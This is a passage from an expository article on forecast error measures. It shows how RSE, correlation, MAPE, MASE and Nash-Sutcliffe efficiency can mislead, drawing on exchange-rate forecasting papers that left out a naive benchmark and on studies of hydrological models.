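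### Survey forecasts of the Chilean peso

*Predictability beyond accuracy* (Pincheira, Reus and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a monthly survey by Chile's central bank. Economists, consultants and financial executives forecast the peso's exchange rate against the dollar 2, 11 and 23 months ahead, and the bank publishes the median forecasts around the tenth of the month. The study covers April 2012 to April 2024 and splits the period after May 2018. The later part includes the social unrest of 2019, the pandemic and a sharp fall in the peso.

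They compared the survey with a forecast of no change from the peso's closing price on the day before publication. Earlier work had used the price at the end of the previous month, which gave the survey about ten extra days of information. Using the later price lowers the RMSE of the no-change forecast by 17% at the one-month horizon, so some of the survey's earlier success may have come from those extra days.

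All their correlations use returns, the change in the logarithm of the exchange rate from the day before publication to the target date. The peso averaged 588 per dollar from 2001 to September 2019 and 824 from then until April 2024. If the correlations had used the level of the exchange rate instead, the survey would have scored higher just for following that rise after it had happened.

Testing each of the three survey forecasts at nine horizons gives 27 comparisons in each period. Before June 2018, the survey had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast in 23 of them. Afterwards, it had a higher RMSE in all 27, yet its average correlation with actual returns rose from 0.216 to 0.284. For each survey forecast, the table shows the results at a tested horizon close to the forecast's own.

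| Survey forecast | RMSE relative to no change, 2012–18 | RMSE relative to no change, 2018–24 | Correlation, 2012–18 | Correlation, 2018–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, tested at 2 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 11 months, tested at 11 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 23 months, tested at 24 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

In the later period, the survey's 11-month forecast had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual return, against about −0.07 for a forecast that extends the peso's average past drift, but the survey's RMSE was 14% higher. The survey repeatedly underestimated how far the peso would fall. Its 11-month forecast was too low by about 7.5% on average, and at two years all three survey forecasts were too low by more than 10%.

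Pincheira and colleagues conclude that the survey predicts the peso, with stable correlations and unstable accuracy. But the correlations in the table fell by more than half at two months and at two years, and in the later period neither differed significantly from zero. The long horizons also leave little independent evidence, since the later period's 71 months are enough for only three two-year returns that don't overlap. Neighbouring two-year returns share 23 of their 24 months, so the series of returns moves slowly and nonsense correlation can reappear. The study uses standard errors designed for overlapping data, but these tend to be too small when there are so few separate periods.

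The more convincing evidence comes from a test in which they estimated the survey's bias and scale errors each month from the previous 74 observations and used those estimates to correct the new forecast. They report that the corrected forecasts were significantly more accurate than the original ones, especially at medium and long horizons. They made the same kind of correction as the baker, but with data available at the time rather than in hindsight.

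### Concordance correlation

The concordance correlation coefficient, which Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, is a compromise between correlation and squared error. It lowers the ordinary correlation when the forecasts have the wrong level or spread. With $b$ for the bias and $s_y$ and $s_f$ for the standard deviations of outcomes and forecasts,

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 r s_y s_f}{s_y^2 + s_f^2 + b^2}.$$

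Concordance equals 1 only if every forecast is exactly right. The bakery's forecasts have a concordance of 0.82, compared with a correlation of 0.92, and the depot manager's forecast of $2t$ has a concordance of 0.50, compared with a correlation of 0.99. A constant forecast has a concordance of 0, whereas its correlation is undefined, so a researcher can use concordance on predicted changes and include the naive forecast. *The Many-to-Many Mapping* (Pandit and Schuller, 2019) reports that a series of competitions on recognising emotions from audio and video switched from RMSE to concordance.

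When calculated on levels, the concordance correlation coefficient still gives high scores to lagged copies of the series. The naive forecast scores about 0.998 on the 1,518-day random walk. Concordance and squared error can also rank forecasts differently, depending on how widely the forecasts vary. Pandit and Schuller derived the range of concordance values that a given MSE allows. At an RSE of 0.5, for example, concordance can range from 0.80 to 0.92. The highest value goes to forecasts that make every swing 50% too large, and the lowest to forecasts that make every swing 50% too small.

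Shrinking a weak forecast therefore lowers its concordance. The forecast with a correlation of 0.3 and an MSE of 1.4 has a concordance of 0.30, which falls to 0.17 after the correction that reduces its MSE to 0.91.

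## Have these measures led published research astray?

In Lai and colleagues' LSTNet results, exchange rates look the easiest to forecast of the four datasets. The best RSE for exchange rates rises from 0.018 at three days ahead to 0.045 at 24 days, but is less than half the best RSE on any other dataset at the same horizon. The best CORR is also highest for exchange rates, except at the shortest horizon, where it is 0.979, compared with 0.985 for solar power. Yet this is the only dataset on which LSTNet did not have the best scores.

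### LSTNet's results on exchange rates

Lai and colleagues compared nine methods, including two versions of LSTNet. Neither version had the best score in any of the eight comparisons on exchange rates, but one or the other had the best score in all 24 comparisons on the other three datasets. The table gives the RSE of both versions and two much simpler methods.

| Method | 3 days | 6 days | 12 days | 24 days |
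|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.0228 | 0.0279 | 0.0353 | 0.0445 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0184 | 0.0274 | 0.0419 | 0.0675 |
| LSTNet, skip version | 0.0226 | 0.0280 | 0.0356 | 0.0449 |
| LSTNet, attention version | 0.0276 | 0.0321 | 0.0448 | 0.0590 |

Autoregression predicts each currency as a weighted sum of its own recent values. Ridge regression uses the recent values of all eight currencies and keeps the weights small. Lai and colleagues acknowledged that LSTNet did slightly worse than both methods, and explained that exchange rates lack the repeating patterns LSTNet was designed to find.

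LSTNet's forecast is the sum of an autoregression and a neural network's output. The skip version's RSE is within 1% of plain autoregression's at every horizon, so the neural network probably added almost nothing here.

None of the nine methods is the naive forecast, although it is just an autoregression with a weight of one on the last value and zero on all other terms. Without it, a reader can't tell whether any of the nine did more than copy the last value. The earlier estimate of the naive forecast's RSE, about 0.019 at three days and 0.054 at 24 days, is too rough to show whether they did.

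The best method also depends on the measure. For forecasts six days ahead, the lowest RSE is 0.0272, from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar past patterns. Ridge regression is almost level at 0.0274, but its CORR is 0.972, while the Gaussian process has only 0.819. If the Gaussian process had matched ridge regression on seven of the eight currencies, its correlation on the eighth would have been about −0.25. CORR was useful here because it showed that the Gaussian process must have done badly on at least one currency, which would hardly affect pooled RSE if that currency was the yen or the yuan.

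At 24 days, CORR is less helpful than RSE. Linear support vector regression has the highest CORR, 0.9370 against 0.9357 for autoregression, but its RSE is 49% higher than autoregression's.

### Papers that copied the setup

Hewamalage and colleagues objected that scaling by the mean is not meaningful for series with trends. They name four papers that adopted the LSTNet setup without checking for trends. They accept that a common setup makes new results comparable with old ones, but point out that every paper that reuses it also inherits any flaw in it.

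One of the four is *Temporal Pattern Attention for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Shih, Sun and Lee, 2018), which introduced a neural network called TPA-LSTM. It used the same four datasets and again included no naive forecast. On exchange rates at 24 days, TPA-LSTM had an RSE of 0.0444 ± 0.0006, shown in bold as the best in the column, while plain autoregression had 0.0445.

At three days, TPA-LSTM's RSE of 0.0174 is 24% below autoregression's 0.0228. The naive forecast's estimated RSE of 0.019 is also below autoregression's, so much of TPA-LSTM's improvement could come from learning to copy the last value more closely.

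Differences in how researchers calculate RSE may have affected another study's conclusions. Ouyang, Ravier and Jabloun re-ran LSTNet, TPA-LSTM and a third neural network under three strategies in *Are Deep Learning Models Practically Good as Promised?* (2022). The first, which they call one-step-ahead, feeds the model the true values as they arrive. The second predicts all the steps up to the horizon at once, and the third feeds the model's own forecasts back in as inputs. On exchange rates at a horizon of three days, TPA-LSTM's RSE rose from 0.018 under the first strategy to 0.122 under the second and 3.2 under the third. They concluded that errors accumulate under the third strategy and that the second largely avoids this.

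The rise from 0.018 to 0.122 may instead reflect a change in how RSE was calculated. Ouyang and colleagues write that they calculated RSE for each series and averaged the results, but their one-step scores for LSTNet are within 6% of those that Lai and colleagues obtained by pooling all the currencies. From the first strategy to the second, TPA-LSTM's score also rises about sevenfold on exchange rates and fivefold on electricity, but only by about half on solar power and traffic. Pooling should lower RSE most on exchange rates and electricity, because the series in those datasets sit at very different levels. If only the one-step scores are pooled, the change of formula accounts for much of the apparent loss of accuracy. The very high scores under the third strategy would still need the explanation that Ouyang and colleagues give.

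They also found that the original normalisation leaked information into the models. Their replacement scales the test set by its own highest and lowest values, which a forecaster would not know in advance either. They left out statistical methods for lack of space, so their study does not provide the missing benchmark.

### Recent papers that still use RSE and CORR

Researchers still report both measures. *DA-SPS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a new neural network on LSTNet's four datasets at the same four horizons, and reported RSE and CORR along with MAE and RMSE. One rival network in its table reaches a correlation of 0.996 on exchange rates three days ahead, but the table doesn't include a naive forecast.

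They forecast only one series from each dataset, so their RSE for exchange rates involves no pooling across series and can be used to check the earlier arithmetic. The middle column below shows the RSE calculated from the formula √(6h/n) for a forecast that copies the last value of a random walk over 1,518 days.

| Horizon | Random walk, last value copied | DA-SPS | LSTNet, as re-run by Zhang and colleagues |
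|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 6 days | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 12 days | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 24 days | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The DA-SPS scores are about what copying the last value would produce. They are slightly lower than the formula gives, but scores on single random walks vary too much for this to show skill. LSTNet's 0.36 at three days is higher than copying the last value would usually score, so beating it by 72% is weak evidence of progress. Pooling probably explains most of the gap between DA-SPS's 0.10 and the 0.018 that ridge regression scored in the LSTNet paper, so these scores don't show that DA-SPS is more than five times worse.

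Eight years after LSTNet, Zhang and colleagues also reprinted the CORR formula with the summation sign still missing. Their version divides by the number of dates too. As printed, it could not exceed 0.026 on 1,518 dates, so they must have calculated their correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 some other way.

Other recent papers define or describe the measures differently:

- *Stock Market Telepathy* (2025), which forecasts national stock markets with MTGNN, uses RSE for the relative squared error without the square root. A score of 0.04 there corresponds to 0.2 in the LSTNet paper.
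- *SpikeSTAG* (2025), which introduces a forecasting network of spiking neurons, prefers RSE and R² to MSE and MAE because they allow "fair comparison across datasets". Its printed R² divides each squared error by the squared deviation of that single outcome, so one outcome exactly at the mean makes the result undefined. It also gives the range of R² as 0 to 1, although a forecast worse than the mean has a negative R².
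- *Forward Target Propagation* (2025), which proposes a way of training neural networks, prints both formulas correctly but describes root relative squared error as a measure of absolute accuracy. It measures accuracy relative to the mean.

These papers show that the habit has lasted, but not how common it is. They also show that researchers don't always check the formulas they print, though a wrong formula in a paper doesn't mean that its results are wrong.

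### Autoformer and the missing naive forecast

The best-documented failure on exchange rates comes from papers that used the same data but different measures. Hewamalage and colleagues compared the naive forecast with Autoformer on standardised data, using both Autoformer's published results and their own re-run. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Horizon | Naive forecast | Autoformer, published | Autoformer, re-run |
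|---|---|---|---|
| 96 days | 0.078 | 0.197 | 0.149 |
| 192 days | 0.158 | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| 336 days | 0.287 | 0.509 | 0.460 |
| 720 days | 0.817 | 1.447 | 1.552 |

Autoformer's published error is 2.5 times the naive forecast's at 96 days and about 1.8 times at the three longer horizons. The naive forecast's absolute errors are also lower, for example 0.192 against Autoformer's 0.323 at 96 days. Autoformer needs hours on an ordinary processor, or a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, while the naive forecast needs almost no computation. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that Autoformer and every method its paper compared it with are essentially useless on this dataset. They list eight more papers that tested neural networks on the same exchange rates without comparing them with a naive forecast.

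They also object to the task itself. The data skip weekends, so the days are not evenly spaced, and economists have long argued that past prices alone can't predict an efficient market. They ask whether the authors would want their own pension fund to invest using these models.

One published result did beat the naive forecast. FiLM, another neural network, had a reported MSE of 0.727 at 720 days, 11% below the naive forecast's 0.817. Hewamalage and colleagues tried to reproduce this five times with the published code, averaging over five random seeds each time. Their MSEs were 1.100, 1.302, 1.491, 1.218 and 1.261, all worse than the naive forecast, and they concluded that the published result was most likely due to chance.

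Random seeds alone are unlikely to explain the difference, though. The five attempts average 1.27 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the published figure is nearly four standard deviations below their average. A difference in settings, code or data seems more likely. Whatever the cause, the re-runs did not reproduce the advantage over the naive forecast.

Later models have come closer to the naive forecast. *TimePro* (2025) reports MSEs of 0.085, 0.178, 0.328 and 0.817 at the four horizons. Its table covers eleven methods, and none of their 44 exchange-rate results has a lower MSE than the naive forecast at the same horizon. The best result is TimePro's tie at 720 days. *Gateformer* (2025) reports 0.081, 0.167, 0.312 and 0.744, which are higher than the naive forecast's MSE at the first three horizons and 9% lower at the last.

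That lead rests on little evidence. The test set has about 1,518 days, enough for only two non-overlapping 720-day periods, and the eight currencies tend to move together. The naive figures also come from a separate study, and small differences in setup could change the closest comparisons. But if the exchange rates are close to random walks, several years of new models have mostly been approaching a score that the naive forecast could have achieved from the start.

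### What the re-tests say about RSE

The re-tests show that the Autoformer and FiLM papers lacked a necessary benchmark. Hewamalage and colleagues used neither RSE nor CORR in the re-tests, so the results don't show that RSE reversed a ranking. RSE would not have changed the order anyway, because it ranks methods the same way as RMSE on any single test set.

The same omission occurs on seasonal data, which don't resemble a random walk. The paper that introduced Informer, another long-horizon network, won an outstanding paper award at the AAAI conference in 2021. It compared Informer with a version of ARIMA that can't represent seasons, although the paper's hourly electricity data have strong daily and weekly patterns. Hewamalage and colleagues added the seasons to ARIMA and tested it at the longest horizons. Its MSE on electricity consumption fell from 1.370 to 0.433, compared with 0.582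 for Informer. On electricity transformer data, it fell from 0.659 to 0.140, compared with 0.257 for the better of two versions of Informer.

The Informer and Autoformer papers both reported MSE and MAE. Researchers also left out strong simple benchmarks when they used those measures, so RSE can't be the main cause of the omission.

These measures may still have made it easier to miss that the naive forecast had been left out. Readers who see an RSE or standardised MSE well below 1 may conclude that a method has beaten a benchmark without asking whether that benchmark was any good. If the Autoformer paper had divided its errors by those of the naive forecast, its 96-day result would have been 2.5 instead of 0.197, which would have made it obvious that the method did worse than the naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend relative measures partly for this reason.

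However, there is little direct evidence that low scores misled the researchers. Lai and colleagues said that LSTNet had no advantage on exchange rates, and the Autoformer paper describes the same data as hard to predict. Both groups recognised that the series lacked a repeating pattern, but neither tested the forecast that suits such series.

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that R² can be almost perfect on a random walk. The mathematics is sound, and they name two papers that used R² to judge forecasts, one of which is also on their list of stock-market studies without a naive benchmark. But they did not re-test the forecasts in either paper, so we don't know whether those forecasts were worse than copying the last price.

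### Evidence from hydrology

Hydrologists have much better evidence that people can misread the number itself. Their Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) equals 1 − RSE² on a single series. They have argued about it since the 1970s, and Gupta et al. (2009) cite seven papers on its suitability, the earliest from 1975. In 1978 Garrick, Cunnane and Eamonn Nash, who co-invented the measure, proposed a stronger benchmark than the overall mean, the average flow on each calendar day over many years.

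*Do Nash values have value?* (Schaefli and Gupta, 2007) applied the calendar-day benchmark to three mountain rivers with a strong yearly cycle of flow. The first two columns of figures come from that paper, and the others are calculated from them.

| River | NSE, hydrological model | NSE, calendar-day average | RSE, model | RSE, calendar-day average | Reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
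| Rhone | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 41% |
| Lonza | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Drance | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 21% |

The model scores nearly the same on all three rivers, but it improves on the calendar-day average more than twice as much on the Lonza as on the Drance. In an earlier study of these rivers, Schaefli and her co-authors got efficiencies above 0.9 just by trying random values for the model's seven parameters.

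Vis, Lewis and van Meerveld (2018), in *The goodness-of-fit myth in hydrological modelling*, note that some authors call a model good once its efficiency passes a fixed value such as 0.7. The calendar-day average reaches an efficiency above 0.7 on all three rivers, although it contains no information about the current year's weather.

To compare a model with a better benchmark, Schaefli and Gupta replace the mean in the formula with the benchmark's own predictions. If NSE$_b$ is the benchmark's efficiency on the same data, their benchmark efficiency is

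$$\text{BE} = 1 - \frac{1-\text{NSE}}{1-\text{NSE}_b}.$$

They use it on rivers fed mainly by rain. The benchmark for these rivers is the rainfall, scaled to the river's average flow, delayed by a day or two and smoothed over several days. The three cases below all have an efficiency of 0.87, which is equivalent to an RSE of 0.36.

| Case | NSE, hydrological model | NSE, smoothed rainfall | Benchmark efficiency |
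|---|---|---|---|
| Rietholzbach, 1987–2000 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Leaf River, 1948 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Leaf River, 1978 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The two Leaf River results come from the same model, which researchers had fitted to 1948. Compared with smoothed rainfall, the model did considerably worse in 1978 than in 1948, yet its score was equal in both years. In this documented case, the score alone wrongly suggests that the model works just as well on new data, and the problem does not depend on a trend or a random walk.

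The evidence applies to the measure but not to forecasting in general. These models calculate a river's flow from rain that has already fallen, whereas a forecaster doesn't know the future weather.

### Should hydrologists drop the measure?

The dispute intensified again in 2025, when G. P. Williams published a paper subtitled "A rant with data and suggestions for better practice". He argued that the Nash-Sutcliffe and Kling-Gupta efficiencies reflect the variability of the river as well as the model's accuracy, and that hydrologists should report RMSE and MAE instead.

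Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, agree that hydrologists often interpret these scores uncritically, but reject Williams's remedy. They argue that RMSE also depends on how variable a river's flow is, so a map of RMSE would still mix model accuracy with flow variability. They add that Williams gave little attention to earlier research, and that a shared score lets hydrologists compare models in standardised tests.

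Their point about RMSE is correct. A large, variable river usually has larger errors in cubic metres per second than a small stream, even if the model is equally good on both. On one river over one period, the choice of measure doesn't change how models rank. The disagreement is about comparisons between rivers, which neither measure can make without a suitable benchmark for each river.

The defence based on shared tests is weaker if the scores are unstable. *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling* finds substantial sampling uncertainty in both efficiencies across a large set of rivers, because a few very large squared errors strongly affect the scores. A small difference between two models' scores may therefore depend on a handful of floods.

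Habit also helps explain why researchers still use the measure. *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology* (Melsen, Puy and colleagues, 2025) examines the social reasons for its adoption and links its spread to the growth of computing. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a similar process in machine learning, where researchers adopt the measures used in previous papers so that they can compare results.

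### How much harm is documented?

For exchange rates, the documented harm is that researchers published and compared elaborate methods that were less accurate than copying the last value, because they had left out that benchmark. They put effort and computing time into these methods and gave readers a false picture of progress. For rivers, the documented harm is that equal scores hid large differences in what the models added.

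RSE or CORR may plausibly have led reviewers to accept weak forecasts, or kept researchers from looking for better benchmarks, since a forecast that repeats the last value gets excellent scores on both. But this is an inference, because none of these studies collected evidence about how reviewers and researchers read the scores. The studies also do not document anyone losing money by trading on such a forecast.

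It is much easier to determine whether LSTNet and its successors beat the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Lai and colleagues made their exchange-rate data public, and scoring the naive forecast at their four horizons takes only a few lines of code.

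## Do other scale-free measures cope better with non-stationary series?

Measures that divide by the naive forecast's error handle trends and random walks much better than RSE. They can mislead on other series, especially those where copying the last value is a bad forecast. Measures that divide by the outcomes, such as percentage errors, still give better scores on a growing series, and they have other problems too.

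Two parcel depots both handle 100 parcels a day when the test begins, with random noise of 5 parcels. One stays at that level and the other grows by one parcel a day. The forecaster knows the underlying line in both cases, so the RMSE is 5 parcels and the MAE about 4. Since the forecasts are equally good, a measure that copes with trends should give them about the same score. The last column shows the naive forecast on a random walk at about 1.20 dollars per euro, with steps as large as those of the actual exchange rate. All forecasts are one day ahead.

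| Measure | Steady depot | Growing depot, 120 days | Growing depot, 1,200 days | Random walk, 1,518 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.06 |
| Mean percentage error (MAPE) | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Total error over total volume (WAPE) | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| RMSE relative to the naive forecast | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
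| Share of days better than the naive forecast | 65% | 65% | 65% | tie |

### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by that day's outcome:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t}\left|\frac{y_t-\hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|.$$

*Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) calls MAPE the most popular measure in practice, and managers find a figure like 4% easy to understand. But at the growing depot, a miss of 4 parcels falls from 4% of the day's volume to 0.3% as the volume rises from 100 to 1,300. Whether that is a distortion depends on what an error costs. If a company's sales and forecast errors both double every year, MAPE stays level while RMSE keeps rising, and MAPE is the more useful summary. On the random walk, a MAPE of 0.5% only means that the exchange rate moves little in a day compared with its level, and doesn't show whether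 anyone could have predicted the move.

Percentage errors also require a scale with a meaningful zero. A forecast of 12 °C on a day that reaches 10 °C is off by 20%, but in Fahrenheit the same forecast is off by 7%.

On seasonal data, MAPE gives the most weight to errors in the quiet months. If the ice-cream shop sells 50 litres on a summer day and 10 on a winter day, a 5-litre error counts as 10% in summer and 50% in winter. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that anyone who needs to forecast peaks, such as an electricity supplier, needs the opposite weighting.

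MAPE also favours forecasts that are too low. Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example by Kolassa and Schütz in which demand is equally likely to take any value between 10 and 50. The forecast with the lowest MAE is 30. Lowering it to 22 raises MAE from 10 to 11.6 but cuts MAPE from 44% to 38%. MAPE gives each outcome $y$ a weight of $1/y$, so the forecast $f$ with the lowest MAPE has half the total weight on either side. That means $\ln(f/10) = \ln(50/f)$, so $f = \sqrt{500}$, or about 22.4.

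The choice of error measure can change whether adjusting a forecast appears to help. Davydenko and Fildes studied a manufacturer of household and personal care products whose staff had adjusted 4,779 computer-generated sales forecasts. The adjustments raised MAPE from 48% to 57%, but reduced the error by 10% as measured by the average ratio of the two forecasts' MAEs. The gap was widest for upward adjustments, where MAPE rose from 39% to 62% while the MAE ratio showed a 4% improvement. The worst upward adjustments tended to fall in months when sales turned out low, and dividing by low sales magnified their percentage errors.

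The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the sum of outcome and forecast instead:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{200\,|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|}.$$

Unlike MAPE, symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) gives the same score when the outcome and forecast are swapped, but it scores over- and underforecasts of the same size differently. If 100 parcels arrive, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 67%, whereas MAPE gives 50% for both. If no parcels arrive, every forecast except zero scores the maximum of 200%, even a forecast of one parcel.

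Some forecasters take logarithms of the outcome and the forecast and score the difference. When errors are small, this difference is close to the percentage error, and it suits series that grow by a steady percentage. But Hewamalage and colleagues warn that taking logarithms makes large errors at the high end of such series look small.

### Dividing by total volume

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up the errors and the outcomes before dividing:

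$$\text{WAPE} = \frac{\sum_t |y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{\sum_t |y_t|}.$$

Unlike MAPE, WAPE doesn't become infinite because of a single day with no sales, and quiet days don't dominate it. But like RSE, it uses one divisor for the whole test window. At the growing depot, WAPE falls even faster than MAPE, from 2.5% over 120 days to 0.6% over 1,200. If the steady depot loses its biggest customer halfway through the test and volume drops from 100 parcels to 20, the same errors in parcels give a WAPE of 6.7% instead of 4%.

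Normalised deviation (ND) applies the same formula to all the series in a dataset at once, and some researchers also call it WAPE. ND has the same weighting problem as pooled RSE because every error has the same divisor, but differences in level between the series don't shrink ND as they do pooled RSE.

### Relative errors, one date at a time

A relative error divides the forecast's error on each date by a benchmark's error on the same date. If the benchmark is the naive forecast, the divisor adjusts as the series moves. From day 2 to day 6, the baker's absolute errors were 2, 0, 3, 1 and 3 kg, and the naive forecast, which copies the previous day's flour use, would have missed by 4, 2, 4, 2 and 4 kg. The relative errors are therefore 0.5, 0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75.

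Researchers disagree about how to average such ratios. The arithmetic mean of the five ratios is 0.5. The geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0 because the forecast for day 3 was exactly right. If flour use had not changed on one of the days, that day's naive error would have been zero and its ratio infinite.

Very large but finite ratios cause more trouble in practice than infinite ones, because the failure is easy to miss. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance, so their average doesn't converge as you collect more forecasts. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* proposed replacing extreme ratios with fixed limits, which keeps the score finite but makes it depend on the limits the researcher chooses.

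The geometric mean is less sensitive to extreme ratios, but it can favour a method that is usually accurate but occasionally makes very large errors. Davydenko and Fildes compare a method whose errors have heavy tails with one whose errors follow a normal distribution. In one version, the heavy-tailed method has a 10% higher RMSE, but its geometric mean relative error is 0.76, making it 24% better by that measure.

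Infinite variance also invalidates the usual significance tests. The Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether two forecasts differ in accuracy, divides the average difference between their losses by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) simulated two equally accurate forecasts 10,000 times. The test statistic had the right distribution for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but not for percentage errors or for daily ratios to the naive error.

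His simulated outcomes average zero, which is about the worst case for percentage errors. They would not have this problem at a depot that never handles fewer than 80 parcels. The result for relative errors is more general, because the naive forecast's error can come close to zero on any series.

### Ratios of whole error measures

It is safer to average first and divide afterwards. Relative RMSE is the forecast's RMSE divided by the benchmark's RMSE over the same dates:

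$$\text{RelRMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\hat{y}^{\,b}_t)^2}},$$

where $\hat{y}^{\,b}_t$ is the benchmark forecast. If the benchmark is the mean of the test outcomes, this is RSE. If it is the naive forecast, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, identify it with Theil's U2, a statistic named after the econometrician Henri Theil. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* dates Theil's statistic to 1966, so a scale-free measure suited to random walks was available half a century before LSTNet. For the baker, relative RMSE is √(23/56), or 0.64.

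The change of benchmark explains the depot results. The naive forecast's mean squared error is 51 at the growing depot and 50 at the steady one, because a day's growth adds only 1. The ratios are 5/√51 = 0.70 and 5/√50 = 0.71, and neither depends on the length of the test. On a random walk, the naive forecast scores exactly 1 because it is compared with itself, and other methods can beat that only by luck.

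Level shifts also do little damage to relative RMSE. Suppose a forecaster knows the current level of the household's water use but misses the day a lodger moves in and raises it by 120 litres. Over 100 days, the jump raises the forecaster's relative RMSE from 0.71 to 0.76, which is fair because the forecaster missed it, whereas RSE improves from 1.00 to 0.37.

All this assumes a short, constant horizon. If the researcher makes every forecast from one date, the naive forecast for the growing depot stays flat while the outcomes rise. The trend line's relative RMSE is then about 0.49 over 12 days, 0.07 over 120 days and 0.007 over 1,200 days, so the score again depends on the length of the test window. A better benchmark for that test starts from the last value and adds the average past daily growth for each day ahead.

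Several series raise the question of how to average their ratios. Davydenko and Fildes recommend a geometric mean, which they call the average relative MAE (AvgRelMAE). If $r_i$ is the forecast's MAE on series $i$ divided by the benchmark's, and $n_i$ is the number of forecasts for that series,

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_i r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}.$$

They argue that halving the benchmark's error on one series and doubling it on another should cancel out. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, whose geometric mean is 1, while their arithmetic mean of 1.25 makes the benchmark look better. This argument is convincing if only proportions matter. But if the benchmark misses by 10 kg on both series, the forecast misses by 5 kg and 20 kg, an average of 12.5 kg. The benchmark then wastes less flour, so the arithmetic mean ranks them correctly.

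The geometric mean has another advantage, which doesn't depend on this argument. Dividing method A's average by method B's gives

$$\frac{\text{gmean}(\text{MAE}_A/\text{MAE}_b)}{\text{gmean}(\text{MAE}_B/\text{MAE}_b)} = \text{gmean}\!\left(\frac{\text{MAE}_A}{\text{MAE}_B}\right),$$

and the benchmark cancels. A researcher can't change the ranking by choosing a convenient benchmark. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, average relative errors this way, and limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme task can't decide the result.

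### Scaled errors

Relative RMSE needs enough test forecasts to estimate the benchmark's error. If there is only one forecast per series, it turns back into a relative error with all its infinities. Hyndman and Koehler's solution in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* was to take the divisor from the training data, which are usually much longer. With $T$ training values, the mean absolute scaled error is

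$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE on the test window}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}.$$

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) replaces both absolute errors with squared ones and takes the square root. For seasonal data, researchers usually replace $y_{t-1}$ with $y_{t-m}$, the value one season earlier.

Hyndman and Koehler tried many measures on three ordinary series, including Disney's monthly share returns and lubricant sales, to show how common infinite scores are. Only MASE gave a usable number on all three.

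Since the divisor is calculated from the differences between neighbouring values, a trend hardly affects it, and a level shift in the training data changes only one day's difference. If the lodger had moved in during a 360-day training period, the household's divisor would be about 1% higher.

### Ranks and win rates

Another way to remove the units is to ignore the size of the errors. Researchers can rank the methods on each series and average the ranks, or count how often one method beats another. Neither approach uses a divisor, so both avoid the problems that divisors cause. In the depot example, the forecaster who knows the line is closer than the naive forecast on about 65% of days, with or without growth.

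Because ranks ignore the size of the differences, however, a method can win narrowly on nine series, fail badly on the tenth and still come first. Average ranks also depend on which other methods are compared. Suppose method A beats method B on two series and loses on a third. A then leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two methods that are worse than both on the first two series but fall between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B overtakes A although neither method's forecasts changed. Shchur and colleagues report win rates, which similarly depend on the other methods, but add their average relative error to show how large the differences are.

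### Where the naive yardstick fails

RSE makes the naive forecast look excellent on a random walk, whereas naive-based measures make guessing the mean look skilled on pure noise. Guessing the mean takes no skill there, but its RMSE is 29% lower than the naive forecast's, which gives it a score of 0.71, the same as the steady depot's. Hewamalage and colleagues add that the naive forecast is even worse on a series that tends to alternate between high and low values. If each value's expected deviation from the mean is −0.8 times the previous value's, the best forecast has a relative RMSE of only 0.32.

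#### Long horizons

MASE usually divides by the naive forecast's one-step-ahead error in the training data, whatever the horizon of the forecasts being measured. On a random walk, errors grow with the square root of the horizon, so even the naive forecast has an expected MASE of about 3.4 over the next 24 days and about 6.6 over the next 96. A MASE above 1 at a long horizon therefore doesn't mean that a method is worse than the naive forecast at that horizon. You can fix this by calculating the divisor from naive forecasts with the same horizons in the training data, but Hewamalage and colleagues note that this makes MASE harder to calculate and interpret.

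#### The wrong season

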